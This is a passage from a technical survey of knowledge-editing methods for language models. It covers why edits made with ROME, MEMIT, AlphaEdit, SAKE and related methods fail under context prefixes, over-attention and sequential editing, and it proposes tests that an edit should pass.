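CoRE's extra robustness came with little further loss of general ability. Its general ability scores were within half a point of MEMIT's, although both methods left Mistral about 6 points below the unedited model. A stronger penalty tended to make edits less successful when there was no prefix, so Park and colleagues had to tune it for each model. CoRE's advantage also depended on the model. In GPT-J, success after a related word was 76.7% with CoRE and 69.3% with MEMIT, but EMMET reached 79.2% without the collapse it caused in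 Llama 3.

Park and colleagues attribute CoRE's robustness partly to attention. They measured how often the related word received more attention than any other word in the prefix. In plain text, this share fell for words related to the old answer, from 61.8% in the unedited Llama 3 to 57.8% after CoRE and 59.1% after MEMIT. The two drops are similar, so they can explain only a little of the difference between the methods there. In users' messages, the share fell by 3 points after CoRE and rose by about 1 point after MEMIT.

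### Superficial editing

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, studied prefixes that point to the old answer more directly. They call an edit *superficial* if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but returns to the old one after such a prefix. In their example, an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" brings Biden back. They used three kinds of prefix:

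- a summary of the old answer from Wikipedia, up to three sentences long
- the old answer repeated several times
- a question that contains the entity, the relation and the old answer

The table shows how often the edited models returned to the old answer on facts from CounterFact. AlphaEdit is a newer method that restricts the weight change to directions that should not affect other stored facts.

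| Method | Llama 3 8B: Wikipedia | Llama 3 8B: repetition | Llama 3 8B: question | Qwen2.5 7B: Wikipedia | Qwen2.5 14B: Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 54.95% | 61.74% | 38.37% | 55.95% | 59.52% |
| MEMIT | 52.75% | 40.15% | 37.21% | 34.52% | 74.21% |
| PMET | 70.33% | 66.67% | 39.29% | 47.62% | 75.79% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.53% | 68.18% | 34.52% | 53.57% | 72.62% |
| Fine-tuning | 49.45% | 30.68% | 29.07% | 53.57% | 45.24% |

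For the Llama 3 facts tested with the Wikipedia prefix, ROME and AlphaEdit both scored perfectly on the usual test, which has no prefix. A perfect score on that test is clearly weak evidence that an edit will hold.

Xie and colleagues built the test set only from cases in which at least one editing method had already failed, so these percentages don't estimate how often edits fail in ordinary use. They used ROME to edit facts already stored in a model and kept only the cases in which a prefix brought the old answer back. They did the same with MEMIT and MEND, then combined the three sets.

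The selection also affects comparisons between methods. ROME's 54.95% largely reflects the share of the combined set that came from its own failures. AlphaEdit had no part in the selection, so its 72.53% is more informative. It shows that prefixes that make an older method's edits fail usually make AlphaEdit's fail too, at least in Llama 3. The methods rank differently in the two Qwen models, so the table doesn't show that any one method is generally the most fragile.

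### Two effects of the prefix

To find out how a prefix undoes an edit, Xie and colleagues used activation patching on models edited with ROME and MEMIT. They ran each model with and without the prefix, then copied single vectors from the run with the prefix into the run without it. Copying affected the answer at two positions. At the last token of the entity's name, vectors from early layers lowered the new answer's probability. At the final position, vectors from later layers had a stronger effect and made the old answer more probable than the new one.

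The logit lens helped to explain the first effect. In roughly layers 5 to 15 of Llama 3, the prefix lowered the new answer's probability, as read from the vector at the entity's last token, but the old answer still ranked below the new one. The prefix seems to hinder enrichment with the new fact without loading the old one. This would be expected if the prefix altered the entity's key and so weakened the edit's effect, although Xie and colleagues did not measure the keys.

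Late attention layers bring back the old answer. Setting the output of a few of these layers to zero stopped it from overtaking the new one. The researchers then used the logit lens to find individual heads whose output gave the old answer a probability above 10%, and switched those heads off.

| Model and method | Old answer, before → after | New answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 57.2% → 35.6% | 16.5% → 20.7% |
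| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 56.9% → 37.4% | 15.7% → 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ROME | 57.8% → 36.5% | 11.8% → 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 57.5% → 32.4% | 12.2% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ROME | 55.7% → 40.0% | 14.0% → 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MEMIT | 55.0% → 37.3% | 13.8% → 22.2% |

The heads contribute, but the old answer remained ahead in every row. Some drop in its probability was expected because the researchers had chosen heads that promote it, so the new answer's gain is more informative. In Llama 3 with ROME, the new answer gained only about 4 of the 22 points that the old answer lost, and the rest went to other words. Switching off the heads removes part of the interference but doesn't restore the edit.

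Xie and colleagues traced the old answer further, to particular directions in each head's output. A head's output is a weighted sum of fixed directions, with weights that depend on the prompt. For one head in layer 27 of Llama 3, the most important 5% of directions alone put the old answer among the top five tokens in 64% of cases, and the new answer in 5%.

They conclude that these heads hold the original knowledge. But their prefixes are all about the old answer and normally name it, so the heads may be copying "Joe Biden" from the prompt, as the heads behind contextual entrainment do. The related words in CHED are a better test because those sentences leave out the old answer. Even there, "iPhone" could promote "Apple" by association, much as "France" promoted "French", even if the model used no stored fact about Tim Cook.

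A useful control, which neither study reports, would be to edit the model's stored employer for someone who never worked for Apple and then mention the iPhone. If the model answered "Apple" for that person too, the cue alone would be responsible. If it did so only for Tim Cook, some of the original fact must have survived the edit.

The original associations may survive because an edit keyed to "Tim Cook" should leave most of what the model associates with "iPhone" unchanged, including Apple. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in one direction, so a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same fact with Seattle first.

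### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

ROME is based on the assumption that a fact is best edited where causal tracing locates it. Meng and colleagues tested this by applying ROME at different tokens and layers of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the name and in the middle layers. They generalized best to paraphrases at layer 18, fairly close to layer 15, where restoring a vector during causal tracing had the largest effect.

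Hase and colleagues (2023) challenged this assumption. Hochman and colleagues summarise their results as showing that the most effective places to edit often differ from those that localisation methods identify. Park and colleagues therefore chose which layers to edit with MEMIT by trying different sets of early and middle layers and keeping the ones that performed best, rather than relying on causal tracing. For GPT-J they chose layers 2 to 4, whereas the original MEMIT experiments used layers 3 to 8. For Llama 3 they edited only layer 3.

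Hochman and colleagues offer an explanation based on the paths they found in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. A model needs several layers to assemble a fact, so an edit can succeed by interrupting any necessary step, even if the layer it changes does not store the fact. They also found that the paths are partly interchangeable. For 35.4% of the prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen, they could join the beginning of the main path to the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer.

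Information can also move from the entity's name to later tokens before it reaches an edited layer. In half of Llama's main paths, at least one layer had to pass information about the entity to later tokens. About 15% of all paths in the two models required this as early as layer 0. An edit to layer 3 cannot change what later tokens received from earlier layers. Those early layers probably pass on little more than the entity's identity, but later layers might be able to use it to retrieve the old attribute.

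This could explain why an edited model still has access to the old answer, but Hochman and colleagues did not study edited models. The results from Xie and colleagues also count against one simple version of the explanation, in which a backup route rebuilds the old fact at the entity's name. In that case, the old answer should have overtaken the new one there, but in the early layers it did not. A route through later tokens would fit both sets of results.

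### Steering instead of rewriting

If editing a few weights leaves other routes to the old answer open, one alternative is to intervene after those routes converge. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) leaves the weights unchanged and edits the vector at the final position in the last layer, just before the model converts it to logits.

They also define a fact more broadly than a single prompt. For an edit to the US president, they collect paraphrases and logical consequences, such as prompts about the president's son. They run these through the unedited model and save the final vectors, then run them again with added instructions that lead the model to give the updated answers. This produces one cloud of vectors for the old fact and another for the new one. SAKE then finds a linear function that moves the first cloud onto the second:

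*new vector = A × old vector + b*

The matrix A and the vector b are chosen to match the average and the spread of the second cloud. With one-number vectors, if the old cloud had an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the new one an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, the function would be:

*new value = 10 + 3 × (old value − 2)*

An old value of 3, one standard deviation above its average, would become 13, which is also one standard deviation above the new average.

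Scialanga and colleagues report that, in tests on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, SAKE's edits were more robust to context than those of earlier methods. They were responding partly to Ma and colleagues (2024), who found that an edited model can also return to the old fact when the text is long or noisy, or when the prompt casts doubt on the new fact. Each SAKE edit is also easy to remove because it is a separate function, whereas reversing a change to the weights can damage the model further.

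SAKE applies an edit only to prompts that are close enough to the edited fact. It measures the distance between a representation of the prompt and the average representation for that fact, and applies the function if the distance is below a threshold. A high threshold covers more paraphrases but also alters answers to unrelated questions. If the threshold is low, a distracting sentence can move the prompt too far from the average, so the function isn't applied and the model answers as it did before the edit.

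## How edits change the use of context elsewhere

An edit can succeed and still cause errors about other entities. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used the ROME editing method to make GPT-2 Medium place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

### When the new answer spreads

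CounterFact's test for side effects misses this one because its prompts leave out the edited entity. For example, after an edit that changes the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, the test prompts the model for Montesquieu's native language. It counts how often the model still gives "French" a higher probability than "English".

In their new test, CounterFact+, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues put the edited fact before the test prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table shows how often each model preferred the right answer.

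| Model and editing method | Original test | Edited fact stated first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78% | 52% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 76% | 14% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77% | 32% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning of one layer | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 79% | 33% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning of one layer | 79% | 54% |

The added sentence also misleads the unedited models, probably because any word in the prompt becomes more likely as an answer. The edit's own effect is the gap between the edited and unedited models in the last column. For ROME, this gap is 38 points in GPT-2 XL and 30 in GPT-J, compared with 2 and 4 points on the original test.

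Comparing two answers still misses changes in the probabilities of other words, such as a rise for "Vatican" after the Louvre edit. The researchers therefore also used the KL divergence, on which the Jensen–Shannon divergence is based, to compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after the edit.

In GPT-J, stating the edited fact first made this divergence about 5 times as large for ROME and 11 times as large for MEMIT, but only 1.6 times as large for fine-tuning. Both models in the comparison receive the same prompt, so the ordinary effect of the added sentence cannot explain the increase.

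### Too much attention to the edited name

In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with newer models and added a test of the edited entity's other attributes. For instance, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in New York could also give "New York" as the tower's color.

They attribute both kinds of error to attention. The vector that ROME writes at the entity's name can make the new answer probable both by carrying that answer and by drawing the final position's attention away from the rest of the prompt. In GPT-J, the wrong answer tended to be more probable when a head's attention to the edited name grew more (correlations of 0.55 and 0.53 on the two tests).

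A patching experiment gives stronger evidence. When the researchers gave the edited GPT-J the unedited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers, the wrong answer's probability fell by 54% on one test and 90% on the other.

Their repair, SADR (Selective Attention Drift Restriction), adds a penalty to the search for the new vector:

*penalty = γ × sum over selected heads of KL(attention before the edit, attention after it)*

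It selects a head only if the head attends to the edited name more than any head in the same layer did before the edit. γ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows how often the right answer was more probable than the edit's answer when 1,683 facts were edited one at a time.

| Model | Question about | Unedited | ROME | ROME with SADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Another entity | 62% | 30% | 49% |
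| GPT-J 6B | Another attribute | 80% | 12% | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B | Another entity | 64% | 52% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | Another attribute | 93% | 29% | 48% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Another entity | 58% | 9% | 35% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Another attribute | 84% | 15% | 35% |

SADR helps in every row, but the entity's other attributes remain badly damaged. Wang and colleagues suggest that the edit may erase or obscure some of them. SADR also weakens the edit more than the usual success rate shows. On paraphrased prompts in Llama 3, the new answer was still more probable than the old one 97% of the time, but its average probability fell from 64% to 47%.

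Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that ROME and MEMIT edits succeed through over-attention, which is more than a side effect. They trained a single mask that sets chosen entries of an edited weight matrix to zero, then applied it to edits it had not been trained on. In GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, the masks zeroed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the entries. In 68% to 82% of the unseen edits, the original answer again became more probable than the new one. A mask trained on other facts could hardly have supplied these answers, so most of the original facts must have survived the edits. In the two models the researchers analysed further, the mask also removed the later attention layers' extra support for the new answer.

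When they kept the mask active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need this mechanism, but more than a third of the edits succeeded without the masked weights. Wang and colleagues had also made 100 edits in which the search could not exploit the attention weights. About half still gave the new answer a probability above 95%, and these edits did less damage to other entities than ordinary ROME edits of the same facts. Over-attention therefore seems to be necessary for only some edits.

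### Facts that depend on their training text

ROME and MEMIT need each new fact split into an entity, a relation and an answer, but most information comes as running text. A simple way to teach a model from such text is *next-token training*, in which the model learns to predict each token of a passage from the tokens before it.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, taught passages to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in this way. They used ordinary fine-tuning and two versions of LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices. They then asked about the facts in the order the passage presented them. Scores fell for later facts, by up to 56% on a measure of word overlap with the right answer. *Where is the answer?* (2024) had already found that fine-tuned models struggle with facts from the middle or end of a training document.

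Zhou and colleagues tested whether the models had failed to learn the later facts by restoring the original preceding text before each question. They made sure this text did not contain the answer. The right answer's probability almost recovered, so the models had learned the facts but needed the surrounding text to retrieve them. The researchers call this *context reliance*. It differs from displacement because the model fails to retrieve a fact when text is missing from the prompt, rather than when a cue is added. A new passage about the same person would be a useful control, since any relevant text might help somewhat.

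Next-token training can change how a model uses context elsewhere because it links the new answer to everything the model attends to while predicting it. Suppose a passage gives Messi's date of birth and then says he won the 2022 World Cup. Training on this passage may strengthen the link between "World Cup" and the combination of "Messi" and the date, although only the name matters.

Zhou and colleagues prove that a single training step can have this effect in a simplified one-layer transformer. In their model, one relevant token and one context token receive almost all the attention. If they receive equal amounts, the scores are:

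*with both tokens: new answer = η, old answer = r/√2*

*with the relevant token alone: new answer = η/√2, old answer = r*

Here η is the size of the training step and r is the strength of the relevant token's existing link to an old answer. With η = 0.8 and r = 0.71, the new answer wins only when the context token is present:

| Tokens in the prompt | New answer | Old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant token and context token | 0.80 | 0.50 |
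| Relevant token only | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Removing the context token takes away part of the new answer's support and lets the old association count in full. But the result depends on the step size. With η = 1.1, the new answer would score 0.78 without the context token and still win. The proof therefore shows how context reliance can arise, but not that longer training must produce it. In practice, training Llama 3 for 30 steps instead of 10 did not remove the decline. Among Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones declined more steeply.

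Two obvious remedies failed. Training on separate sentences slightly improved recall of later facts but made recall of early ones much worse, perhaps because words such as "he" no longer had anything to refer to. Training on several paraphrases of the passage lowered scores at every position.

The researchers' own method, COIN (Context-Independent editing), penalises differences between predictions from the full text and predictions from only the last few tokens:

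*penalty = average over positions of KL(P(next token | all earlier tokens), P(next token | last k tokens))*

The value of k was 5 for instruction-tuned models and 10 for base models. A second penalty limits changes to the layer's outputs for general text. The decline from the first facts to the last was 41.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 22.9% with COIN. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3, the overall word-overlap score on sentence completions rose from 51.8 to 60.2. It stayed at 51.8 with only the second penalty, so this gain depended on the first.

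A window of five tokens can leave out the person's name. When it does, matching the two predictions risks teaching the model to give the new answer for other people too. Zhou and colleagues checked that general language ability survived 256 edits, but such a check might not detect whether the new answer had spread to other people.

### A thousand edits and the weighing of evidence

A model that answers using retrieved documents must often choose between a document and its own stored answer. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (Anand, 2026) tests whether 1,000 successive edits change this choice for unedited facts.

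The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 174 facts that it answered confidently before editing. None of these facts shared an entity with the edits. For each one, Anand wrote four passages. One agreed with the model's stored answer, and the others gave a different answer as a genuine update, as a plain false claim, or as a false claim with unsupported authority. The score compares the two answers:

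*score = log P(different answer | question, passage) − log P(stored answer | question, passage)*

An average of these scores can hide the damage, because the model may shift towards the passage for some facts and towards memory for others. Anand therefore measured how much the scores varied between facts and whether the decisions with the largest margins were still the most reliable.

The second measure ranks the decisions from most to least confident and averages the error rates at every cut-off. Suppose a model makes one mistake in four decisions. If the mistake is its least confident decision, the error rates among the top one, two, three and four are 0%, 0%, 0% and 25%, which average about 6%. If the mistake is its most confident decision, the average is about 52%, although accuracy is the same.

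| After 1,000 edits | MMLU accuracy | Variation in scores, compared with before | Increase in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.75% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random changes of similar size | 62.50% | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| LoRA, cautious settings | 62.75% | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 0.53 | 0.164 |

The cautious LoRA edits left accuracy on MMLU unchanged but made the model's confidence much less reliable for deciding whether to follow its stored answer or the passage. These edits mostly moved the model towards its stored answers, while MEMIT moved it towards the passages, but the average error rose by about the same amount with both methods.

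To test whether general damage could explain the result, Anand made random changes to the weights at five levels of severity. The most severe changes cut MMLU accuracy to 37.25% and harmed the model's prediction of ordinary text nearly as much as the LoRA edits, which had made it about three times worse. Yet they raised the average error by only 0.088. MEMIT raised it more, even though the model edited with MEMIT kept far better general ability.

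Another control trained each edit towards a different fact's answer. After 100 edits with a more aggressive LoRA setting, this control reproduced the entire loss of variation, so Anand treats that setting's result as an artefact of fine-tuning. After 1,000 edits, the control destroyed the model, so it was no longer informative. The evidence therefore rules out random damage more convincingly than it rules out a general effect of training on many short answers.

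The effect also appeared in Mistral 7B, but its size varied threefold depending on the order of the edits. In a retrieval test that included one correct, one outdated and one misleading document for each question, Qwen's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after the LoRA edits and to 45.4% after MEMIT. Ordinary searches would rarely return documents that conflict so evenly, so the test probably exaggerates the loss in normal use.

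AlphaEdit failed in a different way. After its edits, the model's MMLU accuracy was 27.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so we can infer little from its other scores about how it weighs evidence. Yet all the edits succeeded, and results on the usual test of unrelated facts looked normal.

The collapse depended on how the edits were ordered and batched. With the same edits in two other orders, accuracy was 24.5% and 51.75%, and with batches of 200 edits it was 57.5%. Anand used the published settings but estimated the statistics used to protect other facts from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000, which may have contributed to the collapse.

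### Tests an edit should pass

Taken together, the failures suggest four tests. The examples assume an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York.

| Test | Example | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Related words before the question | Mention the Seine, then ask where the Eiffel Tower is | "New York", as without the mention |
| Other entities after a mention of the edited one | Say that the Eiffel Tower is in New York, then ask where the Louvre is | "Paris", as often as before the edit |
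| The fact without its training text | Ask where the Eiffel Tower is, with none of the passage that taught the new location | "New York", as with the passage |
| Good and bad documents on unedited facts | Supply a sound or an unreliable document about the capital of Poland | The model accepts good documents and rejects bad ones as well as before |

The second and fourth tests need the unedited model's answers for comparison, because the model may not have given the reference answer even before the edit. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked 2,000 questions from a common test of unrelated facts and found that the unedited Llama 3 8B's answers matched the reference answers on only about 33% of them. They recommend comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, much as Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues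 did.

A negated prompt is also a useful test. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, found that models edited to give Danielle Darrieux's native language as English also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine editing methods failed this kind of test on all four datasets. An unedited model might make the same mistake by answering "French", so this test also needs a comparison with the unedited model.

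AlphaEdit's collapse shows that researchers also need to test the model's general ability. They should test it after the last edit and repeat this with the edits applied in several orders, since one favorable order could hide the damage.
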